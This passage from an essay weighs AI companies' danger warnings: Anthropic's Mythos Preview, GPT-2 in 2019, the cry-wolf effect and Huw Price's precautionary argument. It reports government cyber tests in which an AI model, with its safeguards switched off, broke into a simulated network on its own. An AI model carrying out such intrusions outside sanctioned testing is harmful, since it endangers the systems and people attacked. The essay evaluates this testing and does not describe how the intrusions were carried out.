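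Anthropic's forecast that others would soon have similar abilities came true quickly. On 1 December the AI Security Institute published results for three OpenAI models in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The simulated network was harder than the one Mythos Preview had faced in April, and its designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately left a way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

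The Next Web's headline, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), did not mention that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching, or that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. In September, the testing company Irregular had found that GPT-6 Astra could exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets but could not break into fully hardened ones (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). The evidence that AI can defeat strong, actively defended networks is therefore still incomplete, though far stronger than it was in April.

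Anthropic was right to warn about Mythos Preview and to restrict it for a while. Outside tests confirmed that the model was much better at exploiting software flaws than earlier models, and rivals caught up within months, so giving defenders a head start was useful. Anthropic overstated how certain it was about the thousands of flaws it said the model had found, and the evidence that the model was much better at finding flaws remains weak. Harm on the scale Anthropic feared has not occurred, but attackers did not have the model in April, so nobody can tell what they would have done with it.

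### The return of GPT-2

On 8 April, a Hacker News user reposted Slate's 2019 article about GPT-2. One commenter wrote that the repost was "obviously in response to Mythos". Another called Mythos the current "too dangerous" hype, and a third wondered when people would recognise the "doom marketing playbook". One suggested that a model is too dangerous only until a competitor releases a better one.

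Others in the thread defended both companies. A commenter who had read the whole Mythos report thought OpenAI had been right to pause in 2019, because GPT-2 was an early sign of what such models would become. Another pointed out that OpenAI had declined to let everyone download the full GPT-2 model for free, while Anthropic was declining to sell general access to a model it had no plan to give away.

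| | GPT-2 (2019) | Claude Mythos Preview (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| How specific was the claim? | Four kinds of misuse that OpenAI could imagine | Named flaws, counts of working exploits and the cost of finding them |
| Who checked it? | Reporters tried it before launch, and specialists studied it later | Partner companies used it before launch, AISI tested it in April, and Epoch AI reviewed the evidence in June |
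| What did withholding it cost? | Little revenue, since OpenAI was a non-profit research group | Two months of general sales, up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations |
| What followed? | Copies within six months, full release after nine, and no strong evidence of misuse | A similar model on sale after two months, rivals with comparable skills, and more flaws found and exploited |

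The cost to Anthropic is some evidence that it was sincere, but weaker evidence than the figures suggest, because free use costs a company less than its list price and can turn partners into paying customers. Anthropic had already set the price partners would pay once the free use ended. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a similar limited release, and that some analysts thought such releases were more about marketing than safety.

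GPT-2 is a good reason to ask for evidence when a company calls its model dangerous, but it doesn't show whether Mythos Preview could write an exploit. OpenAI was guessing in 2019 how people might use convincing text, while Anthropic in 2026 was mostly describing things its model had already done, which other people could try to reproduce. GPT-2 better illustrates the limits of withholding a model. Other groups copied it within six months, and rivals caught up with Mythos Preview about as fast, so withholding either model could only delay the spread of its abilities.

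### Do false alarms weaken later warnings?

The cry-wolf effect is the loss of trust in warnings after earlier ones seemed false. The best evidence for it comes from weather forecasting, where warnings are frequent and people can usually tell within hours whether they were right.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009), compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Roughly three in four tornado warnings were false alarms. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where that share was higher, after the study controlled for other differences. A typical increase in the false-alarm rate (one standard deviation) raised expected deaths by 12 to 29% and expected injuries by 14 to 32%. A plausible explanation is that people in those places had stopped taking cover, but this is an inference, because the study could not observe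 how people responded to warnings.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested behaviour directly in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. With advice from a computer, participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. Participants who received more false alarms trusted the advice less, followed it less often and made worse decisions. However, slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly change whether participants followed the advice.

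AI warnings differ from tornado warnings in ways that could make the effect weaker or stronger. Tornado warnings come from the same weather service each time, whereas OpenAI warned about GPT-2 and Anthropic warned about Mythos Preview. Still, blaming Anthropic for OpenAI's alarm is only partly unfair, because two of Anthropic's co-founders had worked on the GPT-2 announcement. People also disagree about which AI warnings were false. A warning can't prevent a tornado, but a warning about software can lead people to repair it, and if the repair prevents the harm, the warning looks like a false alarm.

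In the Hacker News thread, some people used an old alarm to dismiss a new one, but they may have distrusted AI companies anyway. The September poll for Politico suggests that any cry-wolf effect on the wider public is limited. About twice as many Americans thought AI leaders believed their own warnings as thought the warnings were marketing.

No experiment seems to have tested whether earlier warnings about AI change how seriously people take new ones. Researchers could remind a random half of participants about GPT-2, show everyone the same warning about a new model, and compare how seriously the two groups took it. They should also tell some participants that OpenAI had admitted its uncertainty in 2019, because headlines that left this out may have made the original warning look more mistaken than it was.

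### Warning about disasters that probably won't happen

A warning can be justified even if the disaster never comes. The philosopher Huw Price made this argument about AI in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), a reply to a Nature editorial that had dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering. His rule is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. Hospitals follow this rule when they treat many patients with chest pain as possible heart attack cases. They accept that most of these alarms will be false because missing a heart attack is much worse than examining a healthy person.

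Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management claimed to be aiming for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price suggested commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude guide to the highest acceptable risk for a technology that might kill everyone.

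The same reasoning applies to smaller disasters. A precaution is worth taking if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost. Anthropic estimated that cybercrime might cost the world around $500 billion a year. If Project Glasswing cost the full $104 million in free use and donations, it would have to prevent only about 0.02% of one year's losses to break even. This leaves out Anthropic's lost sales and the partners' work, but even if the project cost ten times as much, it would have to prevent only about 0.2%.

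Price's rule seems to reward exaggeration. If a big enough disaster justifies action however unlikely it is, anyone can demand action by describing a worse one. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger persuades someone to hand over his wallet by claiming stakes so large that even a tiny chance the claim is true seems to outweigh the money.

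Price replied that people should rely on experts to judge which warnings deserve attention, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The objection is weak against the Mythos warning, because outside testers had seen the model carry out simulated attacks. It is stronger against warnings of extinction, which nobody can test in the same way. Experts also disagree widely about extinction, and some of them work for companies that may gain from being thought powerful. Price acknowledged that major figures were on both sides, but argued that the sceptics have the heavier burden of proof because their mistake would do more harm.

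His argument covers whether to take a risk seriously, but not how loudly to announce it. A hospital can examine a hundred patients with chest pain without frightening the whole town. Public warnings that usually prove unneeded reduce trust in later ones. If Simmons and Sutter are right about tornadoes, that loss of trust can lead to deaths, so the calculation should include it along with the money.

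Companies may be able to reduce the cry wolf effect by stating how likely they think the danger is. When LeClerc and Joslyn added the probability of freezing to their forecasts, participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions. Anthropic's announcement in April included the number of partners, the price per million tokens and the age of the OpenBSD bug, but no estimate of how likely the severe fallout it warned of was.
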